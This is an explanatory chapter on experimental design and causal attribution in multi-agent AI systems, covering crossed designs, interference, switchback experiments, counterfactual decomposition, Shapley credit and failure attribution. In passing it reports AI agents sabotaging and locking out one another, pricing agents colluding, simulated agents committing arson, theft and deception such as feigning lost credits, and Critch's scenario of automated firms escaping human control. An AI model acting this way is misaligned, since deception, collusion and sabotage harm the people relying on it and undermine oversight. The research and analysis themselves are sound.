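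A joint system may still divide into fast and slow parts, but the division won't separate the agents from the structure. In the best-seller example at $e = 1$, the difference $x - s$ decays at rate 1.8 and the sum $x + s$ at rate 0.2. After a short time, purchases and rank move together, and a single number describes them both. Using one thermometer per room is the same simplification, but here the "room" contains both the agents and the list.

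The analyst can still compare policies by running the joint system under each one, but results from one policy no longer transfer to another. In a separable marketplace, the analyst can reuse the same measurements of an agent for twenty ranking formulas. When agents and rankings shape each other, the analyst has to run the system separately for each formula, long enough for the agents to adapt to it.

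## Experiments that change the agents or the rules one at a time

A simulation can suggest whether a marketplace with bad prices needs new agents or new rules, but confirming it takes an experiment. The obvious experiment changes first the agents and then the rules, holding the other fixed each time. Both steps are easy to get wrong, because the effect of new agents may depend on the rules, and giving new agents to a few households may reveal little about what would happen if everyone had them.

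### Crossing agents with rules

A *crossed design* runs every kind of agent under every set of rules. Suppose a marketplace tries two shopping agents, A and B, under two ranking rules, and scores each combination by how many dollars a household saves per month. The (invented) averages are:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 30 |
| Agent B | 20 | 80 |

Replacing A by B adds 10 under rule 1 and 50 under rule 2. Someone who tested the agents only under rule 1 would think that they hardly matter. Someone who changed one thing at a time, starting from agent A and rule 1, would find that the new agent adds 10 and the new rule adds 20. They would then expect 40 from the combination and get 80. The missing part is the *interaction*:

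$$80 - 30 - 20 + 10 = 40.$$

These 40 dollars appear only when both the agent and the rule change, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. Averaging over the two rules doesn't solve this, because the average effect of replacing A by B is 30 dollars, which isn't the actual effect under either rule.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If the last score had been 60 instead of 80, agent B would have doubled the savings under either rule. There would then be no interaction when measured in ratios, but there would still be an interaction of 20 when measured in dollars.

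An interaction between agents and rules, like the one between thresholds and friendships in Granovetter's crowds, means that neither accounts for a fixed share of the outcome, but their effects can still be separated.

Interactions also take more runs to measure than average effects. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 20 between runs, and the analyst does 16 runs of each combination. The standard error is then 5 for the average effect of replacing A by B and 10 for the interaction, so measuring the interaction equally well takes four times as many runs. A run here means a whole marketplace, because ten thousand agents that share one best-seller list are closer to one observation than to ten thousand.

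### Two experiments with different models

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an experiment close to a crossed design that compared five models and three organisational prompts. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. The first prompt only told the agents to form teams and work together. The second prescribed the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

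The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad under all of them. But agents running on different models worked together in very different ways. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them into the main version, because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still merged most of their changes.

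Organisation may still matter, because a prompt that appoints a CEO only asks the agents to follow a hierarchy. A stronger test would enforce the hierarchy in software, for example by letting only the CEO merge changes. Group size, which is also part of the interaction structure, did have an effect. The merged share fell as groups grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so the effect of group size depended on the model. Anthropic averaged these figures over the three prompts, so they can't be used to tell whether some models responded to the prompts more than others.

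Another of Anthropic's experiments kept the situation fixed and changed only the model. Each of three copies of the same model was instructed to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each up to four hours long, and the models differed in how these conflicts ended. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out, or never reached a settlement. In some Mythos runs, one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done, so more capable models were not gentler throughout.

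Every model got into the conflict, so the situation seems to explain how it started, while the choice of model seems to explain how it ended. But this comparison covers only one column of the table above. Telling the agents about each other at the start, or denying them the power to lock others out, might have made the models look much more alike. Anthropic did change a rule in a separate pricing experiment by removing the agents' private channel, and the agents kept colluding.

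Replacing all three agents also changes both how each one behaves and which agents it deals with. A single Mythos 5 agent facing two Sonnet 4.6 agents might never get its truce.

### Why randomising single agents misleads

Companies usually test a change with an A/B test, which gives the change to randomly chosen users and compares them with everyone else. The test assumes that giving the change to one user doesn't affect another user's result. Such an effect is called *interference*.

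Suppose a thousand shopping agents compete for 100 discounted bags of coffee every morning. The marketplace gives a random half of them a faster way to check prices. These 500 agents get 80 of the bags and the other 500 get 20, so the upgrade seems to quadruple an agent's chance of getting a bag. But if all thousand agents get the upgrade, they will still share 100 bags. The marketplace wanted to know whether the upgrade creates more bargains, but the test measured how it redistributes them.

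Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) measured this error on Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*. The treatment raised the fee guests paid to stay with long-standing hosts, while the control group's fee went down. Guests who saw a more expensive home could book a cheaper one from the control group instead, which made the higher fee look more harmful than it was.

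To measure interference, the researchers ran two experiments side by side. They grouped homes that guests tended to view in the same search. In a quarter of these groups they randomised the fee for each home separately, and in the rest they gave every home in a group the same fee. Comparing the two experiments, they estimated that interference accounted for 32.60 percent of the effect measured when homes were randomised individually. They regard this as a lower bound, which makes sense because guests can still switch between groups.

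A similar experiment with Airbnb's price suggestions estimated the figure at 54.16 percent, but the difference between its two designs could have been due to chance. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) cites an auction experiment in which interference made the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

A marketplace can sometimes choose which side to randomise. It could show a new listing design to only some shoppers, or use it for only some products. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) finds that randomising the side in short supply removes most of the bias under certain conditions, while randomising the more plentiful side can leave the bias in place. The marketplace has no such choice with the faster shopping agents, because only shoppers can receive that upgrade.

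### Direct, spillover, total and overall effects

Epidemiologists have long dealt with interference, because a vaccine also protects people who didn't get it. *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) defined four effects that an ordinary trial tends to mix up. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) explains them with two populations, one partly vaccinated and one unvaccinated.

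The same comparisons work for agents. Suppose one marketplace replaces half of its shopping agents with a new model, and an identical marketplace replaces none. In the unchanged marketplace, every agent pays $12 for coffee. In the other, the new agents pay $10 because they take the discounts, and the old agents pay $13 because the discounts are gone.

Let $Y(1;\alpha)$ be the average price that new agents pay when they make up a share $\alpha$ of the population, $Y(0;\alpha)$ the average price that old agents pay there, and $Y(\alpha)$ the average over everyone. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the effects are:

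| Effect | What it compares | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | New and old agents in the same marketplace | $Y(1;\alpha) - Y(0;\alpha)$ | $10 - 13 = -3$ |
| Spillover | Old agents in the two marketplaces | $Y(0;\alpha) - Y(0;0)$ | $13 - 12 = +1$ |
| Total | New agents in one and old agents in the other | $Y(1;\alpha) - Y(0;0)$ | $10 - 12 = -2$ |
| Overall | Everyone in the two marketplaces | $Y(\alpha) - Y(0)$ | $11.50 - 12 = -0.50$ |

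Hudgens and Halloran call the spillover effect "indirect" and subtract in the opposite order, because a vaccine should lower the number of infections. The total effect is the sum of the direct and spillover effects. The overall effect is a weighted average, in which the new agents contribute the total effect and the old agents the spillover effect:

$$0.5 \times (-2) + 0.5 \times 1 = -0.5.$$

An ordinary A/B test in the first marketplace would measure a saving of $3, six times the overall saving. Each household would also be right to want the new agent, even if everyone would pay $12 again once all households had it.

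The direct effect can even overstate the true benefit of an intervention. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often multiplied a vaccine's direct effect by the number of people vaccinated and assumed that the true benefit was larger. Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025) used a simulated epidemic in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* to show that this assumption can fail. For example, if the disease becomes deadlier over time, vaccination may postpone some unvaccinated people's infections until the disease is more dangerous.

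#### Randomising whole groups

Estimating all four effects takes a *two-stage* experiment. The analyst first randomly assigns each group a share of members to treat, such as none, a quarter, half or all, and then randomly chooses which members get the treatment. Comparing treated and untreated members within a group gives the direct effect, and comparing groups gives the other three.

This assumes that the groups don't affect one another. Two marketplaces that buy from the same warehouse would break that assumption.

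Jia and colleagues say such trials are rare among people because they are expensive and hard to justify. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes one exception, a trial in Honduras that varied the share of households treated across clusters of villages and then chose which households to treat. With simulated agents, an analyst can simply copy the marketplace.

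Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, simulated a community that began with 25 agents running on GPT-4o. The agents worked in three factories, sent each other messages and needed resources every day to survive. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one human value at a time in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the agents. They measured the average population over the run as a share of its starting size.

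The outcome changed abruptly rather than in proportion to the share of agents altered. The change came when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, or when about three quarters had a stronger desire for power. An analyst who tested power-seeking in a tenth of such a population would therefore have no reason to expect what happens when most agents seek power. Only five shares were tested, so the exact tipping points could be some way from these figures.

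The critical share can depend on the structure. Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, put 22 simulated cars on a 230-metre ring road. A language model, GLM-4-Flash, adjusted the target speed of some cars every half second, and a standard car-following formula drove the rest. Stop-and-go waves appeared once the language model drove about 23 percent of the cars, or roughly five. On a road with fewer than half as many cars per kilometre, no waves appeared at any share.

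Replacing formula-driven cars with language models has no effect on traffic when the road is empty enough, but disrupts it when the road is crowded. Qi and Guan also tried adding random noise, varied driving styles and delayed reactions to the formula-driven cars, but their speeds still varied far less than with the language model, so simple randomness is unlikely to explain the traffic waves. However, the study used only one model and three runs per setting.

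### Alternating a whole market over time

Often there is only one marketplace, so the analyst switches all of it between rules over time, perhaps by randomly assigning some weeks to the old ranking rule and others to the new one. In this *switchback* experiment, everyone is under the same rule at any moment, so treated agents can't take bargains from untreated ones. The experiment estimates the overall effect of treating everyone rather than nobody, but it can't divide that effect into direct and spillover parts.

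The weakness of the design is *carryover*, where the effects of one rule last into the next period. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, give the example of a ride-sharing company comparing two ways to dispatch drivers. The greedy method always sends the nearest driver. The optimised method sometimes sends a driver from slightly further away, to keep others where the company will soon need them. Right after a switch to the greedy method, drivers are still well positioned, so it does unusually well. After a switch back, the optimised method starts with badly positioned drivers. A simple comparison could therefore severely underestimate the benefit of the optimised method.

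The remedy is to discard the data from just after each switch. Hu and Wager assume that the influence of past treatments shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t/t_{\text{mix}}}$, where $t$ is the time since the treatment and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the system's mixing time. After three mixing times, at most about 5 percent of that influence remains.

The error of a standard switchback provably shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root of the experiment's length, so reducing it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as much data. With well-chosen waiting periods, it takes only a little more than a hundred times as much.

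Waiting for the old rule's effects to fade is harder when agents have memory. If an agent's notes still influence it for two weeks, as in the earlier example, waiting three mixing times would mean discarding six weeks of data after every switch. Some effects never fade. A coffee that reached the top of the best-seller list under the old rule might stay there under the new one because it was already on top. Hu and Wager's assumption excludes such cases. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) also advises caution when carryover is large or the system is changing rapidly. In these cases the analyst is better off using separate copies of the marketplace.

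### Five worlds under the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared whole populations running on different models, in a much richer setting. Ten agents lived for 15 days in a simulated town with over 120 tools and more than 40 places, including a library and a police station. They could write laws and vote on them, and they died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. Four worlds each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and a fifth mixed all four.

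The results differed widely between worlds. The Claude agents all survived, committed none of the crimes that the researchers counted and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 percent of them in favour. The Grok agents all died within four days, after rapid violence and arson. The Gemini agents all survived but committed crimes throughout. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, never voted and died out. In the mixed world, three of the ten agents survived.

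Emergence AI, the company behind the study, builds agent systems for businesses, according to the news site Verdict. Its chief executive used the results to argue that such systems need a separate safety layer based on formal verification. This is a reason to check how many runs the study rests on, though not to dismiss it. The researchers ran each world "several times" without saying how many, and report one representative run of each. They found the same general pattern in the repeats, so the collapse of the Grok world was probably not a fluke. But they don't report how much the runs varied, so readers can't tell which of the smaller differences are real.

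This matters most for the claim that agents behaved differently in mixed company. The table shows violations as a percentage of each model's actions:

| Model | Own world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Only the change for Grok is large. Akkil and colleagues think that more law-abiding neighbours restrained the Grok agents. They may be right, but the Grok-only world lasted four days and the mixed world lasted 15, so the two figures cover different periods. Comparing the first four days of both worlds would be fairer.

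Verdict relayed the company's statement that Claude agents turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed world. That statement rests on three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Deception by Claude agents, however, seemed to fall. In the Claude-only world, they were caught 18 times pretending to have run out of credits, more than agents in any other world. In the mixed world, none of the 12 confirmed deceptions came from a Claude agent, although two agents deceiving at the Claude-only rate would have produced three or four. Both changes are too small to support strong conclusions.

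The model alone also doesn't explain who broke the rules. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 violations, while a third committed only three. These agents had different roles and histories, and the study doesn't separate the effects of role and history.

Akkil and colleagues conclude that safety analysis should look at the whole deployed system instead of the model in isolation. Their results support testing agents alongside other agents. But like the persuasion experiment by Laustsen and colleagues, they don't show that agent behaviour and system dynamics are inseparable. A two-stage version of the study could replace one, three or five Claude agents with Grok agents in many copies of the town and see how the remaining Claude agents change.

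The study also held the rules fixed, so it can't show how much they matter. Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, mentions that researchers can vary the platform's role structures and systems of government too. Running the Grok agents under a stricter government would start to show what effect the rules have.

### Processes that persist whoever takes part

Swapping the agents had large effects in the Emergence worlds, but Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that it would make little difference to some of the most dangerous outcomes. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps.

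Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. Different people may lead at different times, which makes it agent-agnostic. If you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

The harmful example is a story about companies that automate their management to keep up with competitors. They trade more and more with each other, people gradually lose control over them, and they eventually use up resources that humans need to live. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates faster. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, adds that roles and market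 structure explain such outcomes better than the particular firms do.

Critch still thinks agents are relevant, and considers it valuable and arguably necessary both to give all the agents strong preferences against harming people and to reduce the competitive pressure. But Critch claims that fixing or shutting down individual systems won't be enough.

Critics replied that the story depends on badly aligned agents after all. An AI that really served a company's shareholders would also compete and automate, but it would spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, which presumably includes breathable air. It could also warn them about the likely outcome. If looking after people costs a company very little, competition shouldn't eliminate the companies that do it.

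Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A board might tell its automated chief executive to stop consulting it, because consultation is slow and rival companies have already dropped it. The system would be following instructions, and every board might wish that they would all slow down, but the boards fail to agree to do so. Critch also expects that ignoring human values could be a considerable advantage early on, even if looking after people takes few resources in the long run.

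Much of this disagreement is about what a swap experiment would find. One could build a simulated economy of competing firms and replace the agents in a few, half or all of the firms with ones that serve their owners much more faithfully. The simulation would have to let failing firms close and successful ones expand, since competition is supposed to keep the process going. A second set of runs would weaken the competition and keep the original agents.

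If the harm persisted with faithful agents in every firm but disappeared when competition weakened, that would be strong evidence for Critch. If faithful agents prevented the harm under full competition, the critics would be right about where it comes from. The result could also be mixed. Replacing a tenth of the agents might not reduce the harm, because their firms go bankrupt, while replacing all of them prevents it. Critch would then be right that piecemeal fixes fail, but the critics would be right that the agents were at fault.

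The claim that a process is agnostic about its agents only makes sense for a stated range of agents, since agents that refuse to do anything would stop any economy. For example, human drivers and a language model both produce stop-and-go waves in traffic, but cars driven by the standard formula do not. Qi and Guan modelled their ring road on a 2008 experiment in which 22 human drivers produced these waves on a track of the same length.

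## Dividing one outcome between the agents and their environment

Experiments measure the average effect of a change over many runs. But people often want to understand one particular episode, such as the afternoon when coffee briefly cost $40, or a treatment that failed to save a patient. The episode can't be rerun, so the analyst has to reason about a *counterfactual*, in which one action is changed and the underlying chance events stay the same. The difference between the counterfactual and what happened is the effect of that action. The analyst can then ask how much of the effect ran through the other agents and how much through their environment.

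### Keeping the luck the same

The shopping agent from the first example buys a coffee 70 percent of the time when the price is $12 and 30 percent of the time when it is $14. Suppose the price was $12 one morning and the agent bought the coffee. Would it have bought the coffee at $14?

In a fresh trial, the chance that the agent buys at $14 is 30 percent. But its purchase at $12 is evidence about the random draw that morning. Suppose the agent draws a random number between 0 and 1, buys at $12 if the number is below 0.7, and buys at $14 if it is below 0.3. Since the agent bought at $12, the number was below 0.7, and the chance that it was also below 0.3 is $0.3/0.7$, or about 43 percent.

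This is a small *structural causal model*, in which every action and every state follows from its direct causes and a random number. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst works out which random numbers fit the record, changes one action, and recomputes everything after it with the same random numbers.

The record doesn't show how the random number enters the decision. The agent might instead buy at $14 if the number is above 0.7. It would still buy 30 percent of the time at that price, but an agent that bought at $12 would never have bought at $14. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) draw a new random number whenever the circumstances differ from those on record, which makes the answer 30 percent. All three models would fit any log or experiment, because nobody can observe the same decision at both prices, so more data would not settle whether the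 answer is 0, 30 or 43 percent.

The assumption that gives 43 percent is of a kind called *noise monotonicity*, which Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) use in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. The analyst puts the possible outcomes in order and assumes that raising the random number can move the outcome in only one direction along that order, whatever the circumstances. This seems reasonable for a purchase, since an agent keen enough to buy at $14 would presumably also buy at $12. It is harder to defend for a choice between eight medical treatments, which have no natural order. The researchers repeated their hospital simulations with five other orders, chosen at random, and got similar averages, which supports the general pattern more than the result for any single patient. An analyst who can't defend an order can still report a range,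 which for the coffee is 0 to 43 percent.

They also assume that the random numbers are independent. An unlogged server failure that affected two agents at once would break this assumption. Their model lets an agent's action depend only on the current state, so any memory the agent has must be included in that state.

### Splitting the effect of one action

In the simulated hospital, an AI recommends a treatment in each round and a clinician either accepts or overrides it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier. In one failed episode, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation in round 10. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that treatment would have had a 0.82 probability of success if the clinician had given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead. Since treatment actually failed, the total effect of the alternative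 is 0.82.

The drugs could have helped by improving the patient's condition, and also by changing what the AI and the clinician did afterwards. To separate these, the researchers compare three versions of the episode:

| Version | Step 10 | Later actions of AI and clinician | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded ($R$) | Ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Hybrid ($H$) | Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
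| Counterfactual ($C$) | Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The hybrid changes only the agents' later actions, so $H - R = 0.374$ is the part of the effect that runs through the agents, which the researchers call the *total agent-specific effect*. The patient's part comes from going backwards. Starting from the counterfactual, the analyst puts ventilation back but keeps the later actions. This *reverse state-specific effect* is $H - C = -0.446$. The total is the agents' part minus the reverse effect:

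$$C - R = (H - R) - (H - C) = 0.374 + 0.446 = 0.82.$$

The hybrid cancels out, so the equation holds for any episode. Here about 46 percent of the effect runs through the responses of the AI and the clinician, and 54 percent through the patient's condition.

Going backwards may seem roundabout. A more direct way to measure the patient's part would be to give vasopressors at step 10 and make the AI and the clinician repeat their recorded actions. If $S$ is the chance of success in that version, the direct measure is $S - R$. But adding it to the agents' part gives the total only if

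$$C - S - H + R = 0.$$

The left side is the interaction from the crossed design, with the action and the later responses in place of agents and rules.

Another of their simulations shows that the direct measures can fail badly. Two simulated robots carry objects across a grid, following instructions from a language model. Coloured cells impose a penalty, which is much smaller for a robot carrying an object of the same colour. One robot had carried a pink object along a pink route. When the researchers made it pick up a green object instead, the language model sent it along a green route, and in one simulated version the total reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0. But both direct measures are negative, because the penalties are heavy for a pink object on the green route and for a green object on the pink route, so the two measures can't add up to the increase in reward.

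The formula always adds up only because it counts the whole interaction as part of the environment's share. We could equally well measure the environment's share directly, as $S - R$, and leave the rest, $C - S$, to the agents. On the grid, this would turn the agents' share from a loss into a gain. It seems best to compute all four versions and report the interaction separately when it is large.

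The division also depends on which action the analyst changes. When the researchers changed the language model's instruction instead of the robot's choice, the total effect was the same, but all of it ran through the agents. The language model can't touch the objects, so it affects the grid only through what the robots do.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also divide the environment's part across time steps. They set each state's share by how much knowing the chance events there would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the hospital episode, nearly all of the environment's part went to the patient's state at step 13, three steps after the treatment decision.

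### Sharing the agents' part among several agents

The 0.374 still belongs to the clinician and the AI jointly, and dividing it between them raises a new problem. Suppose one agent deletes a file and another deletes its backup. Either deletion alone would be harmless, but together they destroy the data. If we take away one agent's deletion, the data survives, so each agent looks fully responsible and the one failure is counted twice. If we instead start with no deletions and add one, neither agent seems to have done any harm.

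The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, adds the agents one at a time and averages each agent's contribution over all possible orders. Let $v$ be the loss caused by a group of agents, so that $v(\emptyset) = v(A) = v(B) = 0$ and $v(AB) = 1$. Agent A comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its share is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(AB) - v(B)] = 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5.$$

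Agent B also gets 0.5, and the shares add up to the whole loss.

In the hospital, $v$ of a group is the effect of the changed treatment when only that group responds to it and everyone else repeats their recorded actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested 8,728 alternative actions from failed episodes. The sum of the AI's and the clinician's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95 percent, whereas their Shapley shares always added up to it. In the vasopressor episode, about 0.22 of the 0.374 went to the AI's responses and 0.16 to the clinician's. The researchers suggest that a clinician who couldn't have foreseen how the AI would respond should bear only 73.5 percent of the blame for the original decision.

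Shapley shares are the only ones that meet four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- An agent that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Interchangeable agents get equal shares.
- An agent's share depends only on its own contributions, and never falls when they rise.

These are reasonable standards of fairness, but an agent's share doesn't predict how much the outcome would have changed if that agent had acted differently. The data was lost only because both deletions happened, so stopping either one would have saved all of it, not half. Synergy, a later test for emergence, similarly concerns information that agents carry only jointly. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses Shapley values, but bases degrees of responsibility on what agents could have prevented. An agent with an 80 percent chance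 of stopping the outcome bears more responsibility than one with a 40 percent chance.

The calculation also grows quickly, because each additional agent doubles the number of groups. Twenty agents form more than a million groups, so analysts usually sample the orders in which agents are added. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tested this on a simulated failure that needed two faulty steps. The failure would sometimes have happened anyway, which left 0.91 to divide among the steps. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two faulty steps and almost nothing to an irrelevant third one.

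### Replaying from a saved state

With language-model agents, an analyst can often restore the software to the moment before a decision, change the decision, and let the agents continue. This rerun provides evidence that is missing from a log of the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that someone reading a finished log can't tell a cause of a failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

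Replaying doesn't fully preserve the luck, though. The output of models hosted by other companies varies even at the least random setting because, as Shah explains, tiny rounding differences depend on what else the servers are processing. A local model with a fixed seed can replay an unchanged episode exactly. But once the prompt changes, the same random numbers may select quite different words, so in practice the agent gets a fresh draw. The analyst therefore runs the continuation several times to estimate how often it would go well from that point. For the coffee, this gives 30 percent, whatever one assumes about the random numbers. This rate is usually what someone needs to decide what to repair, but assigning blame for one particular afternoon may call for more.

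Fresh randomness can also mislead, because some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt without any correction. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a language model looks for the decisive mistake in a failed run by an agent doing office work for a simulated online shop. The software restores the state before the chosen step, substitutes the model's proposed action, and lets the agent continue, repeating this five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. When the researchers replayed original actions at randomly chosen steps, the agent succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. Across 62 failures, the success rate with corrections from the best of 13 models was 51.3 percentage points higher than with the placebo, though the differences between the models could have been due to chance.

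In one of these failures, nine models corrected an email to the customer. After each correction, the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times, although it succeeded three times under the placebo at that step. Someone reading the log might have found both diagnoses plausible.

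Replaying an early step can also make it look more important than it was, because the agent then makes every later decision again. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. If a support agent decides to grant a fraudulent refund and then issues it, this method identifies the decision rather than the payment.

The saved state has to be complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model, and none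 of the differences changed the final grade. Still, the result shows why an analyst should compare an unaltered replay with the original run rather than with another replay.

An analyst who can restore the marketplace's state could also build the hybrid episode by recording what the agents do after the change and forcing those actions in a copy of the marketplace without the change. This works only if the actions are still possible. For example, a shopping agent can't buy a bag of coffee that had already sold out in the original episode. Replaying an episode through real tools would also send its emails and payments again.

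### Naming the agent and step at fault

Because replaying takes many runs, most automated methods have a language model read the log and name the agent and step at fault. These methods need a definition of fault, and definitions differ. Suppose a purchasing agent enters a wrong quantity at step 10, and anyone can correct it until the order ships at step 40. Who&When, a widely used test from 2025, defines the step at fault as the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure, which is step 10. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which failure was inevitable, which is step 40.

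The best method in the original Who&When study identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of logs and the right step in 14.2 percent, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Newer methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how errors spread from step to step, then uses a model to judge which correction would have saved the run. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) follows the handoffs between agents backwards from the final result. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 natural failures averaging 156 steps, many more than in Who&When, and tested their own method on them.

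| Test | Method | Right agent or role | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 58 hand-crafted logs | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, 126 algorithm-generated logs | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, all 184 logs | Luo and colleagues | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, 1,140 logs | Zhang and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA, 1,140 logs | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |

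Random guessing finds the step in 4.2 percent of the hand-crafted logs and 19.1 percent of the algorithm-generated ones. For Who&When, Luo and colleagues supplied the correct answer to the original task, which someone investigating a real failure often doesn't have. Their 46.2 percent came from Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the smaller, less capable GLM-5.3-Flash did about as well, at 46.7 percent.

People find the task hard too. When two of the annotators in *LongRCA Bench* labelled the same log, they agreed on the responsible role 66.1 percent of the time and on the exact step 40.3 percent of the time. Some of the methods' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

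Much higher scores usually come from failures that researchers created by inserting errors into runs. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 90.9 percent of such cases, but in only 27.1 percent of a set of natural failures. Inserted errors can leave traces in the wording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation identified 95 to 100 percent of the faulty steps in two systems. The classifier could not check a step against the rest of the run, as real diagnosis requires. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, identified 58.8 percent of the faulty steps in one of these systems.

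A method can score well at identifying the step that caused a failure without reading what the agent did. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), always blaming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time, because the labels tended to mark that step. Only 66 of the 596 customer-service agent failures they checked included a step that had made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early.

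These tests also assume that some agent was at fault. When two sellers' pricing agents match each other's increases, correcting any one increase might only delay the next, so there may be no decisive step. A method that must name an agent and a step will still select one of the pricing agents, even if the fault lies with the marketplace for showing them each other's prices.

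## Testing whether the whole has properties its parts lack

When one agent deletes a file and another deletes its backup, the data is lost only because both acted. Giving each agent half the blame tends to hide this. People often call such effects emergent, because the whole seems to be more than the sum of its parts. Information theory offers a way to measure how much of an outcome depends on the agents' combined behaviour rather than on any agent alone. Another approach compares a simple model of the whole group with a detailed model of its members, and can show when it makes sense to treat the group as a single agent.

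### Information that agents carry only together

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a foregone conclusion has none. The *mutual information* between two quantities is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after observing $X$. If a marketplace discounts coffee on a random half of all days, and an agent buys coffee on exactly those days, its purchases provide one bit of information about the discount. If the agent buys at random instead, its purchases provide zero bits.

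Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information that several sources provide about a target. With two agents and a target such as tomorrow's price, *unique* information comes from only one of the agents, *redundant* information from either of them, and *synergistic* information only from both together. Writing $U_1$, $U_2$, $R$ and $S$ for these parts,

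$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S,$$

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2.$$

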